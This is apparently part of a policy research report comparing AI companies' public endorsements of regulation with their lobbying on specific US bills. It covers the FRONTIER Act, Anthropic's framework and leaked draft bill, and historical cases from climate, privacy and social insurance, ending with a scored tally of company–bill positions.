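Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that it was "far too blunt an instrument", and proposed a federal transparency standard for AI developers that could replace state laws. He was therefore willing to accept preemption, but only if federal law imposed duties on developers.

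The moratorium wasn't a binding bill, so it doesn't belong in the tally of company–bill pairs. It still helps to show what a preference for federal rules means. Let F be a federal law with real duties, S a set of separate state laws, and N no law at all. A company that says it wants a federal standard is claiming to prefer F to S. By backing a bare moratorium, it shows only that it prefers N to S. It could honestly hold both views, with the ranking

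F > N > S.

However, a moratorium on state laws changes the company's incentives. While states can legislate, a company that dislikes S has a reason to help pass F. Once Congress has stopped the states, the alternative to F is N, so only a company that prefers F to N still has a reason to push for F. A company with the ranking N > F > S would therefore seek preemption first and then lose interest in F. A company that most wants F should ask for preemption and federal duties together, because the threat of state laws is its best means of persuading everyone else to accept the duties.

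Backing preemption alone is therefore evidence, though not proof, that a company's federal-first condition was insincere. The company might think Congress can agree on only one thing at a time, or that conflicting state laws would do serious damage before Congress agreed on anything.

The complaint about conflicting rules has some merit. CSIS notes that states disagree about key definitions and scope, and that such seemingly small details have often obstructed legislation. A small business selling hiring software nationwide could need a lawyer just to find out which states classify its product as AI.

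Frontier developers have a weaker case, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. Most of the 781 proposals OpenAI counted were never likely to pass, and many had nothing to do with training frontier models. The companies would have a better argument if several states each required their own outside evaluations every 120 days, as Massachusetts may.

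### Duties and preemption in the same bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that finally combined the two. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

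Consumer advocates and unions disliked the preemption, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Their opposition is some evidence against the claim that industry mainly wants a single set of national rules, but they may have objected to other parts of the draft, which also covered cybersecurity, education and the workforce.

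OpenAI had published its own federal blueprint two days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI specified preemption "far more fully" than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which its proposed duties depended. Policymakers would have to create much of what was missing. Leaving that work to them is partly reasonable, since a company shouldn't design its own inspection system. But preemption could take effect as soon as the law did, while the system to replace state rules might take years to build. Because the blueprint proposed duties, it was better evidence of a federal-first position than OpenAI's 2025 letter.

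The sponsors turned one part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July. The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. According to BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. These assessments would be more demanding than the compliance audit in Illinois.

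The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could then seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Wilful violations would be crimes, and each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, compared with a maximum fine of $3 million in Illinois.

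In exchange, states could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. They would keep their laws on consumer protection and children.

Each company's earlier statements suggest how it should respond:

| Company | Features that fit its earlier position | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal rules, preemption, independent assessment | "Light touch" could exclude almost any of the duties |
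| Google | Preemption of state frontier rules | Duties based on training compute rather than application |
| Microsoft | Strict rules confined to highly capable models | Little, since Smith had proposed licences, which are stricter |
| Meta | Preemption; no licence to release weights | Nobody can suspend copies that strangers have downloaded |
| Anthropic | Outside evaluation; power to block dangerous models | Preemption, unless the federal duties are strong enough |

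OpenAI's answer would be especially informative. In Massachusetts, it opposed outside evaluation of models partly because it thought federal experts should handle technical reviews. The FRONTIER Act would put such reviews under federal law, so that objection would no longer apply.

None of the companies' general proposals counts as a position on the bill. Under the stricter attribution rule, TechNet's noncommittal welcome doesn't count as its members' position either. All five pairs should stay unscored until a coder finds a dated statement that names the bill or asks for changes to it.

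### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, six days after the House draft appeared. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios described the company's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In an essay released the same day, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposals.

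The framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review.

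Anthropic recognized that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators, explore licensing them, and perhaps assign them to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators so that none depended on the developer it was reviewing.

Anthropic gave policymakers several options for enforcement. An agency could act if a developer skipped its evaluation, chose an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid new deployments until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go through a court, or could bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

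The framework's condition on preemption is unusually precise. It says Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and only for the functions that regime covers. It also says that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that preemption should be "surgical" and that the government needs more power to block models than "existing proposals in Congress" would give it.

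A reader can check most of this against a bill. In June, a forecaster would have expected Anthropic to lobby for licensed evaluators, a strong blocking power and as little preemption as possible.

### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a 37-page draft federal bill, last edited on 29 September, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, declined to attribute the draft to Anthropic because the company's name appears nowhere in the text. However, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had already publicly acknowledged and defended it. The draft was unfinished, with blank findings, penalty amounts in brackets and several possible titles, including one abbreviated to the AEGIS Act.

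Every page of the draft had a confidentiality notice. Like OpenAI's white paper to the European Commission, the draft shows what a company told officials when it didn't expect the public to read it.

The table compares it with Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act.

| Feature | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
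| Evaluators | Qualified and independent, with licensing as an option | Licensed | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | An agency or, as an option, a court at its request | Commerce, with a hearing and court review afterwards | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds for blocking | A significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk from a bioweapon, cyberattack or loss of control |
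| State laws | Override them only if federal law is at least as strong | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk | Bars state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and state orders suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, gives the threshold for blocking a model as more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The figures come from California law, which uses them to decide what a developer must report and plan for. Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may stop a model, and they may be too high for that purpose even if they are sensible for reporting and planning.

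Commerce would have to persuade the court that a model was dangerous in order to block it. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. It would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. An evaluator's finding of significant risk, which was enough to let an agency seek a remedy under the framework, would be one piece of evidence in Commerce's case under the draft.

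Under the draft, evaluators would assess models every 180 days and would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft did not include the licensing, ratings or random assignment that Anthropic had suggested in June.

### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about the same problem four months earlier, so it can hardly have overlooked it. It may have left out the remedies because few qualified evaluators exist yet, but then it could have let Commerce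 set standards later. The draft never lets Commerce set standards or define what counts as a safe model.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, thought that anyone overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". This objection is hard to answer because the draft would have stopped states from responding to new dangers and left only Congress to do so, which had not yet passed a frontier safety law.

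Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directed the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Commerce would raise that danger in its petition, so a judge wouldn't ignore it, but the text still favoured the developer. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model, because state courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

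Both bills are open to the complaint that they limit federal officials' power to restrict a model. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft barred every federal agency or official except Commerce from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

Both bills also require Commerce to justify a suspension. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce suspend a model before defending its decision, while Anthropic's draft requires it to convince a judge first, so people can keep using the model while the case is decided.

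Which order is better depends on how large the danger is. Let p be the probability that a suspected model really is dangerous, q the probability that a dangerous model causes the harm while the court is deciding, and L the size of that harm. Let c be the daily cost of suspending a harmless model and t the number of days the case takes. Ignoring other costs, suspending first is better if

pqL > (1 − p)ct.

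Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.1, q is 0.05, c is $20 million and t is 7 days. The right-hand side is then $126 million. If the harm would be $1 billion, the left-hand side is $5 million and the government should go to court first. If the harm would be $100 billion, the left-hand side is $500 million and the government should suspend first. The example shows why people who worry about enormous or irreversible disasters found the draft unacceptable, while a company thinking of smaller risks and government mistakes might find it prudent.

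Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about mistakes or abuse, because Commerce's export controls had taken its models offline in June. Hashim thought the draft was clearly written by a company protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". He also thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. The draft's lower computing threshold would cover more models.

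### Anthropic's explanations

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's framework as a bill. He said his team had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic eventually wanted in law.

He conceded most on preemption, saying Anthropic would rewrite that part to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended going to court as a safeguard against abuse of a substantial power, and compared it to urgent cases about workplace safety or chemicals. But he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds taken from California.

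Mowshowitz objected that dangerous chemicals don't threaten humanity with permanent loss of control, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis was the wrong model. It also worried him that Anthropic would offer such a text even as an opening position, since negotiators usually expect to get less than they first request.

Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had supported overriding state safety laws only in return for "a very strong federal standard". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2025 article, in which a transparency standard would have been enough. Anthropic's condition seems to have become stricter between 2025 and June 2026, when the company said transparency was no longer sufficient. The leaked draft was closer to the 2025 condition.

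*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei had again asked Congress to adopt his proposals for all frontier developers, and that the proposals had drawn little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). He said his staff had gone beyond their task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that their language on preemption was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

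Amodei's account explains the preemption better than it explains the rest of the draft. Neither of the flaws he named concerns the court process or the evaluators, and Cimino had defended the court process as a deliberate choice. Even if Amodei never read the draft, members of Congress would reasonably have taken it as Anthropic's position, because the company's lobbyists gave it to them.

### What a draft shows that an endorsement doesn't

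An endorsement can include competing conditions without ranking them. In June, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but also wanted protection from government overreach. To write a bill, its staff had to decide who could block a model and what they would have to prove, and they mostly chose protection from overreach.

Writing a bill also makes it possible to check a vague condition. "Rigorous" and "surgical" could describe many laws, but a reader can see in a bill whether evaluators need a licence and whether a judge must defer to them. By the standard Anthropic set in June, the draft should not have overridden any state law, because its federal duties fell short of the framework's strongest measures. According to Cimino, it did respect two of the framework's other conditions by preserving state liability law and resolving ambiguities in favour of the states.

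A draft is still imperfect evidence of what a company wants, because Anthropic may have included only what it thought Congress would pass. Cimino noted that some members have deep reservations about any law that doesn't restrain regulation. Nobody has leaked comparable drafts from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta, so Anthropic shouldn't rank below them just because its draft became public.

The five-point scale covers positions on other people's bills, so the draft gets no code. A researcher should record it as lobbying and as a new, dated list of conditions. Based on the framework, one would expect Anthropic to accept the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators and emergency orders, and to object mainly if the preemption was too broad. The draft's conditions suggest instead that the company would ask the sponsors to put a court between Commerce and the developer. Amodei has said he will personally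 lobby on federal and state AI policy in the coming months, which should show which forecast was better.

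## Four explanations of the gap between endorsement and lobbying

Anthropic's leaked draft asked Congress for less than the company's published framework did, and the difference has at least four possible explanations. Anthropic may never have wanted strong rules. It may have cared most about one of the conditions it set in June, protection against government abuse. It may have preferred duties that it could meet more easily than its competitors could. Or its lobbyists may have drafted what they thought this Congress would pass. The same explanations could apply whenever a company endorses regulation and then resists a bill, and they lead to different forecasts about the next bill.

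### Endorsement as cover

The most cynical explanation is that endorsing the general idea of regulation has no downside for a company, makes it look responsible, and gives lawmakers a reason to wait for a better bill. If this is right, an endorser will oppose every binding bill, whatever it contains. Daniel Leufer of Access Now took roughly this view of OpenAI's white paper on the EU AI Act.

One historical example is the Social Security Act of 1935, which created the US system of old-age and unemployment insurance. The bill was popular, so employers had reason to hide how much they disliked it. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) reports that business representatives typically expressed vague support for the idea, then attacked the "details" and asked Congress to delay the bill or break it up. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, thought they were trying to kill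 all or most of it. Marion Folsom, a Kodak executive who advised the government on the bill, estimated that only about 5 per cent of employers wanted anything like it.

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative. If someone tells a friend which café they are sitting in, the friend should believe them, because both want to meet. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can convey less as the two sides' interests diverge. A senator can therefore learn something from a company that also wants a workable law but very little from one that wants no law, and both companies may use the same words.

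A specific request can help to separate them. Suppose a company can either keep its objections vague or name an amendment that the sponsor would readily accept. If it names the amendment, the amended bill has a 60 per cent chance of becoming law. If it stays vague, the original bill passes with probability p. A company that secretly wants no law would lose $4 million under the original bill and $2 million under the amended one. Naming the amendment therefore costs it 0.6 × 2, or $1.2 million on average, and staying vague costs it 4p million. It will stay vague if

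4p < 1.2, or p < 0.3.

A company that would benefit from the amended bill would ask for the amendment whatever the bill's chance of passing. On these invented numbers, a request that lawmakers can easily meet is good evidence of sincerity when the bill looks unlikely to pass. When the bill looks likely to pass, even a company that wants no law has a reason to ask for amendments. Anthropic sent its fifteen requests on SB 1047 after the California Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity than they would have been if the bill had seemed likely to fail.

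An endorsement is also more credible if breaking it would hurt the company, for example because journalists or investors would notice. But a company can't easily break a promise as vague as "sensible regulation". The main problem for the cover explanation is that some endorsers do support binding bills, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Illinois.

### Conditions taken at their word

The companies' own explanation is that they mean their conditions and oppose only bills that breach them. If so, a researcher can forecast a company's position by comparing the bill with the conditions recorded beforehand. The forecast is that the company will oppose the bill if it breaches any checkable condition, and will otherwise support it or at least not oppose it. No forecast is possible if all the conditions are too elastic to check, or if the company reveals them only when it opposes the bill, as OpenAI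 did in 2024 when it insisted on federal rules.

Employers' views on workers' compensation fit this explanation well. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers, and Hacker and Pierson quote a historian's figure that 95 per cent favoured automatic compensation for industrial accidents. Employers wanted compensation laws because lawsuits over injuries were expensive and unpredictable. The association endorsed the idea, and states soon began passing such laws. But the association opposed the Social Security Act of 1935 from the beginning.

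Mares, a political scientist, argues more broadly against the assumption that business opposes social insurance, and examines when profit-maximizing firms support new social policies out of self-interest. Her argument makes the stated-preference explanation easier to believe, because a company can mean what it says without being public-spirited. It may want federal AI rules because one set would be cheaper to follow.

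### Rules that cost rivals more

A company may also support a costly law because the law costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy *raising rivals' costs* in 1983. The simplest case is a fixed compliance cost that is the same for every company, such as the cost of a safety team and a yearly audit.

| Invented example | Large firm | Small firm |
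|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Yearly profit before the law | $1 billion | $3 million |
| Yearly cost of compliance | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1 per cent | 25 per cent |

The small firm would now lose $2 million a year, so it closes. Suppose some of its customers move to the large firm and add $6 million a year to its profit. The large firm spends $5 million a year on compliance, so the law leaves it $1 million a year better off.

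*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) warns that calls for regulation from Google and OpenAI could entrench both companies in this way, whatever their intentions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers depend on dominant technology companies for expertise, which gives those companies a chance to promote "rules they are best positioned to satisfy".

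The forecast is that a company will support a bill if compliance would cost it much less than its main rivals, or if the bill mostly requires things that it already does and they don't. Otherwise it will oppose the bill. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, worked out how large the advantage has to be in a model of two competing firms. Let r be the strictness of a climate law and F a firm's ability to adapt to it, so that the law adds r/F to the cost of each unit the firm makes. Firm i's profit is then

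πᵢ = (α + rγᵢ)² / 9, where γᵢ = 1/Fⱼ − 2/Fᵢ.

Here α reflects the size of the market and j is the rival. Stricter rules raise firm i's profit only if γᵢ is positive, which requires Fᵢ to be more than twice Fⱼ. A firm with a slight advantage still loses profit, because the law costs it more than it gains in market share.

Kennard tested the idea on the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. She identified 8,216 publicly traded US firms, though missing data reduced her two main analyses to 2,722 and 531. She estimated each firm's exposure to rivals' costs using two measures, the share of its competitors in places that relied on coal power and the share in places that had coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was correlated with an increase of around 70 per cent in the probability of lobbying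 for the bill, compared with the base rate. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter only if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill, so we can't tell from her data how often firms publicly backed the bill while privately lobbying against it.

The electricity company Xcel Energy changed its mind in this way. In 2004 local utilities including Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement in Colorado, but voters approved it. Xcel then found that the requirement hurt its biggest competitors, older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter one.

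The argument fits AI laws less well than it fits the example of the large and small firms. The heavier duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the small firm would avoid their cost. The licences that Altman and Smith proposed in 2023 were a better fit, because they would have applied to any newcomer that built a powerful enough model. Among the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had similar safety frameworks before California required them. If their compliance costs are also similar, then under Kennard's model none of the three would gain an advantage over the other two by supporting such a law. They might still gain one over Meta, whose open models make some duties harder to meet.

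There is also some evidence against a simple version of the idea that leading firms want strict rules as a barrier to competitors. In the EU's 2020 consultation, Tallberg and colleagues estimated that businesses' support for strict AI rules fell from about 4.4 out of 5 in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest. If the idea were right, we might expect support to rise instead. However, the difference is small, and it compares countries rather than individual companies.

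### Accepting what they cannot stop

The last explanation is that a company's position depends on what the government of the day is likely to do. The company supports the mildest version on offer if some law will pass anyway, and opposes the bill if it can still be stopped.

Hacker and Pierson use this idea to explain why a few employers supported Social Security. Folsom told other employers that legislation was "inevitable". The chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers privately complained that a business advisory council was inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in". Some employers also tried to protect their existing pension plans, and more than 100 reportedly backed an amendment to exempt firms that had them. The Senate adopted the amendment but dropped it in negotiations with the House. Similarly, OpenAI asked California in 2025 to accept its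 signature on the EU's Code of Practice.

Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, distinguish *strategic* support of this kind from *sincere* support, which matches a company's economic interests. They expect strategic support to disappear quickly if the political environment changes. To tell the two apart, they compare a company's position with how it makes money and check whether the company takes the same position everywhere.

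Their best comparison comes from USCAP, a coalition of companies and environmental groups whose proposals became a model for the Waxman-Markey bill. Duke Energy, a member, generated nearly 70 per cent of its electricity from coal. Exelon, another member, generated over 90 per cent from nuclear power and expected gains from the bill worth 36 per cent of its operating income. Support from Duke and other large polluters depended on free emission permits, and these companies stayed in trade associations that worked against the bill. Duke's chief executive had explained such support in 2005 by saying that when a parade forms in Washington, a company can "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". Exelon, by contrast, left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate regulation.

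Carmakers changed position even faster. In 2007 they lobbied against a federal target of 35 miles per gallon by 2020. By 2011 they publicly supported 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025, although they still made most of their money from petrol engines. In the meantime, General Motors and Chrysler had needed a government bailout, the new president wanted stricter standards, and California was planning its own rules, which 13 other states would have followed.

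*Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions and climate policy, argues that companies are most likely to unite against a policy when it would hurt many of them and doesn't look inevitable. Pressure from other coalition members can lead a company to oppose a policy it might otherwise accept.

Lehane's account of OpenAI's strategy fits the political-opportunity explanation closely, since he said California and New York were going to regulate anyway. The change in companies' federal requests between 2023 and 2025 also fits it closely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and linking the request to competition with foreign rivals. This request was much closer to the new administration's priorities than licensing was.

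The rule is easy to abuse, because any law looks inevitable once it has passed. A forecaster has to judge a bill's chances before the company takes a position, using signs such as an earlier vote on a similar bill or a governor's promise to sign one.

### What the climate record adds

Researchers have compared companies' climate statements with their lobbying on a far larger scale than anyone could for AI. *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023), by the think tank InfluenceMap, scored almost 300 large companies on their support for climate policy, including the lobbying of their trade associations. Of these companies, 87 per cent had a target of net zero emissions or something similar. InfluenceMap found that two-thirds of the companies with targets, or 58 per cent of all those it scored, did not sufficiently support the policies needed to meet the Paris Agreement.

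The two-thirds figure doesn't show whether a target predicts lobbying, although it looks like strong evidence for the cover explanation. We would need to compare it with the equivalent share among companies without targets. InfluenceMap came closer to such a test when it compared each company's policy score with the number of its web pages that used net-zero terms. The correlation was 0.11, so the amount of net-zero talk accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores.

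This is a good reason to ignore how often an AI company calls for regulation. It is weaker evidence about endorsements with specific conditions, because a web page can mention net zero without endorsing any law. The share of companies found to be inconsistent also depends on the standard used. HEC Paris' *Most Firms Say ‘Sustainability’, But Lobby Against It* reports that Alberto Alemanno found no alignment between lobbying and sustainability goals at 82 per cent of the firms he analysed.

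Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, studied 836 companies that had been in the S&P 500 between 2008 and 2025. They used language models to find 9,917 public stances on nine partisan issues, 63 per cent of them on climate change. Companies that spent more on lobbying were only slightly more likely to take stances. Stances became more common in months when an issue was prominent in the news, then faded. Only 3 per cent of stances backed a policy by citing the company's own interests.

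These results apply only partly to AI. Conway and colleagues chose issues that are mostly remote from a company's main business, whereas AI regulation is central to OpenAI's. They also compared stances with the amount of lobbying, not with which side companies lobbied for. Their finding about timing is more useful, because it suggests giving less weight to endorsements made while AI is getting a lot of public attention.

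The best evidence on which side companies take comes from *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, by Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024). They examined 288,596 federal lobbying reports from 2001 to 2025 and found climate issues in about a tenth of them. Since the reports don't give companies' positions, the researchers inferred each company's side mainly from its executives' political donations, treating mostly Republican donors as opponents of climate action and mostly Democratic donors as supporters. Companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate action and $195,000 for it.

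Companies with carbon-intensive businesses spent more on opposing climate action, and those with more green innovation spent more on supporting it. Electricity companies divided in the same way, with coal and gas users opposing climate action and companies that relied heavily on nuclear power supporting it. This supports explanations based on economic interest, including competitive advantage, but Leippold and colleagues' main measures don't include what companies had promised in public.

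A forecaster couldn't safely copy their method for AI, because the parties are less clearly divided on it. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and a Republican and a Democrat sponsored the FRONTIER Act together. The broader lesson still applies, since a forecaster can ask how a bill would affect a company's products before reading the company's statements.

Companies have also changed their positions on climate. According to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*, the share of companies lobbying at least partly in line with the Paris Agreement rose from a quarter in 2019 to about half in 2025. A forecast based on a company's 2019 position would often have been out of date by 2025, and AI companies' businesses are changing much faster.

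### The privacy precedent

Privacy law involves many of the same companies, and Lehane named it as the model for OpenAI's state strategy, but the evidence consists of individual cases rather than large datasets. California passed the first broad state privacy law in June 2018. That September, executives from Google, Amazon and Apple told a Senate committee that they would support a federal law. In 2021 Amazon and Microsoft supported a Virginia privacy law that does not let individuals sue companies that break it.

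The companies' support for the Virginia law weakens the cover explanation, because the law was binding. It also weakens the view that they would accept only federal rules. Political opportunity explains their support better, since California had already shown that states would act and Virginia's law gave other states a milder model to copy. But the companies may have liked the law's contents, so this case can't rule out the stated preference explanation.

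Some evidence from Europe supports the competitive advantage explanation. Google's chief executive recommended the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, as a template for AI regulation. Vipra and Korinek report that some analysts saw this as self-interested, because large companies had coped with the GDPR more easily than small ones. The comparison with the GDPR is weaker for frontier AI laws that exempt small developers.

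### Observations that would separate them

Much of what companies do fits several explanations at once. The table gives one situation for each pair in which the forecasts differ.

| Explanations compared | Situation to look for | What the company's response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cover and stated preference | A binding bill meets every condition the company set beforehand | Opposition suggests cover; support suggests it meant its conditions |
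| Cover and competitive advantage | A bill that could still fail would cost rivals far more | Opposition suggests cover; support suggests competitive advantage |
| Cover and political opportunity | Some law is almost certain, and a mild version is available | Opposition to the end suggests cover; support for the mild version suggests political opportunity |
| Stated preference and competitive advantage | A bill meets the company's conditions but exempts its main rival | Support suggests it meant its conditions; opposition suggests competitive advantage |
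| Stated preference and political opportunity | A new government is hostile to rules the company had requested | Repeating the request suggests it meant it; dropping it suggests political opportunity |
| Competitive advantage and political opportunity | A bill would hurt rivals more but has little chance of passing | Spending money to promote it suggests competitive advantage; opposing it suggests political opportunity |

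OpenAI dropped its call for licensing after a change of government like the one in the table. This favours the political opportunity explanation over the stated preference explanation, although OpenAI may have changed its mind for other reasons.

A bill that exempts a company's main rival may be the hardest case to find, because companies tend to choose conditions that suit their businesses. Meta gives away its model weights and wants the law to let developers do so. Supporting a bill that protected open models would both honour Meta's condition and help its business. Only a bill that met the condition but hurt Meta in some other way could show whether the condition or the business mattered more to it.

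## Scoring the predictions and reading a new endorsement

The cases from California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts can test the four explanations, but the EU AI Act can't, because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta had all lobbied on it before they published their endorsements in 2023. The state cases provide thirteen usable company–bill pairs, in which the company spoke about regulation before it lobbied and then took a position clear enough to code.

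| Company and bill | Condition on record beforehand | Breached or met | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | Licences only for future models; no fixed pause; shared liability (2023) | Met | Opposed (−2) |
| Google, SB 1047 | High risk defined by application; chance to cure violations (2023) | Breached | Opposed (−1) |
| Meta, SB 1047 | Freedom to release model weights, implied (2023) | Breached in part | Opposed (−1) |
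| xAI, SB 1047 | None beyond Musk's calls for regulation (2023) | Met | Supported (+2) |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Testing aimed at the most powerful systems (2023) | Met | Did not oppose (+1, then 0) |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | Its requests on SB 1047 (July 2024) | Mostly met | Supported (+2) |
| OpenAI, SB 53 | Federal rules (August 2024) | Breached | Opposed (−1) |
| OpenAI, RAISE Act | Federal rules (August 2024) | Breached | Opposed (−1, late) |
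| OpenAI, Illinois SB 315 | Federal rules (August 2024) | Breached | Supported (+2) |
| Anthropic, Illinois SB 315 | Rules aimed at the most powerful systems (2023) | Met | Supported (+2) |
| OpenAI, Massachusetts | No technical testing by states; no patchwork of state rules (August 2025) | Breached | Opposed (−1) |
| Google, Massachusetts | High risk defined by application (2023) | Breached | Opposed (−1 or −2) |
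| Anthropic, Massachusetts | Outside evaluation of the most powerful systems (June 2026) | Met | Supported (+2) |

"Opposed" covers −1 and −2 on the five-point scale. Every other code counts as not opposing, including Anthropic's final 0 on SB 1047.

### The judgment calls

The tally omits several possible pairs. It doesn't cover Illinois's SB 3444 or the 2025 moratorium. Anthropic's support for the RAISE Act has no date, Microsoft's position on SB 1047 isn't established, and no company has a recorded position on the FRONTIER Act.

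OpenAI's federal condition counts from August 2024, when the company first stated it clearly. Every state bill failed to meet it, but a forecaster in 2025 would certainly have relied on it. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom can't supply a condition for SB 53, because the letter was lobbying on that bill. Anthropic's July 2024 letter was lobbying on SB 1047, so it supplies conditions for SB 53 but not for SB 1047.

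Four of the "breached or met" entries could reasonably be coded differently. SB 1047 required no licence to release weights but made developers take care over some modified copies, which is coded here as a breach of Meta's condition. Musk had set no condition, so his endorsement was not strictly conditional. SB 53 did not include the narrower whistleblower rules Anthropic had requested, and the request is coded as non-essential. In Massachusetts, Anthropic's June 2026 framework replaces its 2024 concern about giving auditors too much discretion.

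Some of the positions are also uncertain. OpenAI didn't name SB 53 in its letter on the bill, and its lobbying on the RAISE Act is known mainly from what Lehane and Calvin said afterwards. News outlets reported Google's opposition in Massachusetts without giving its terms.

### The scores

If companies mean their conditions, they should oppose the bills that breach them and no others. The count is:

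| | Opposed | Did not oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition breached | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Conditions met | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

This rule is right for 11 of the 13 pairs (85 per cent), whereas always guessing "oppose" would be right for 7 (54 per cent). Opposition followed 6 of the 7 breaches (86 per cent) but only 1 of the 6 other cases (17 per cent). Both wrong predictions were for OpenAI, on SB 1047 and SB 315.

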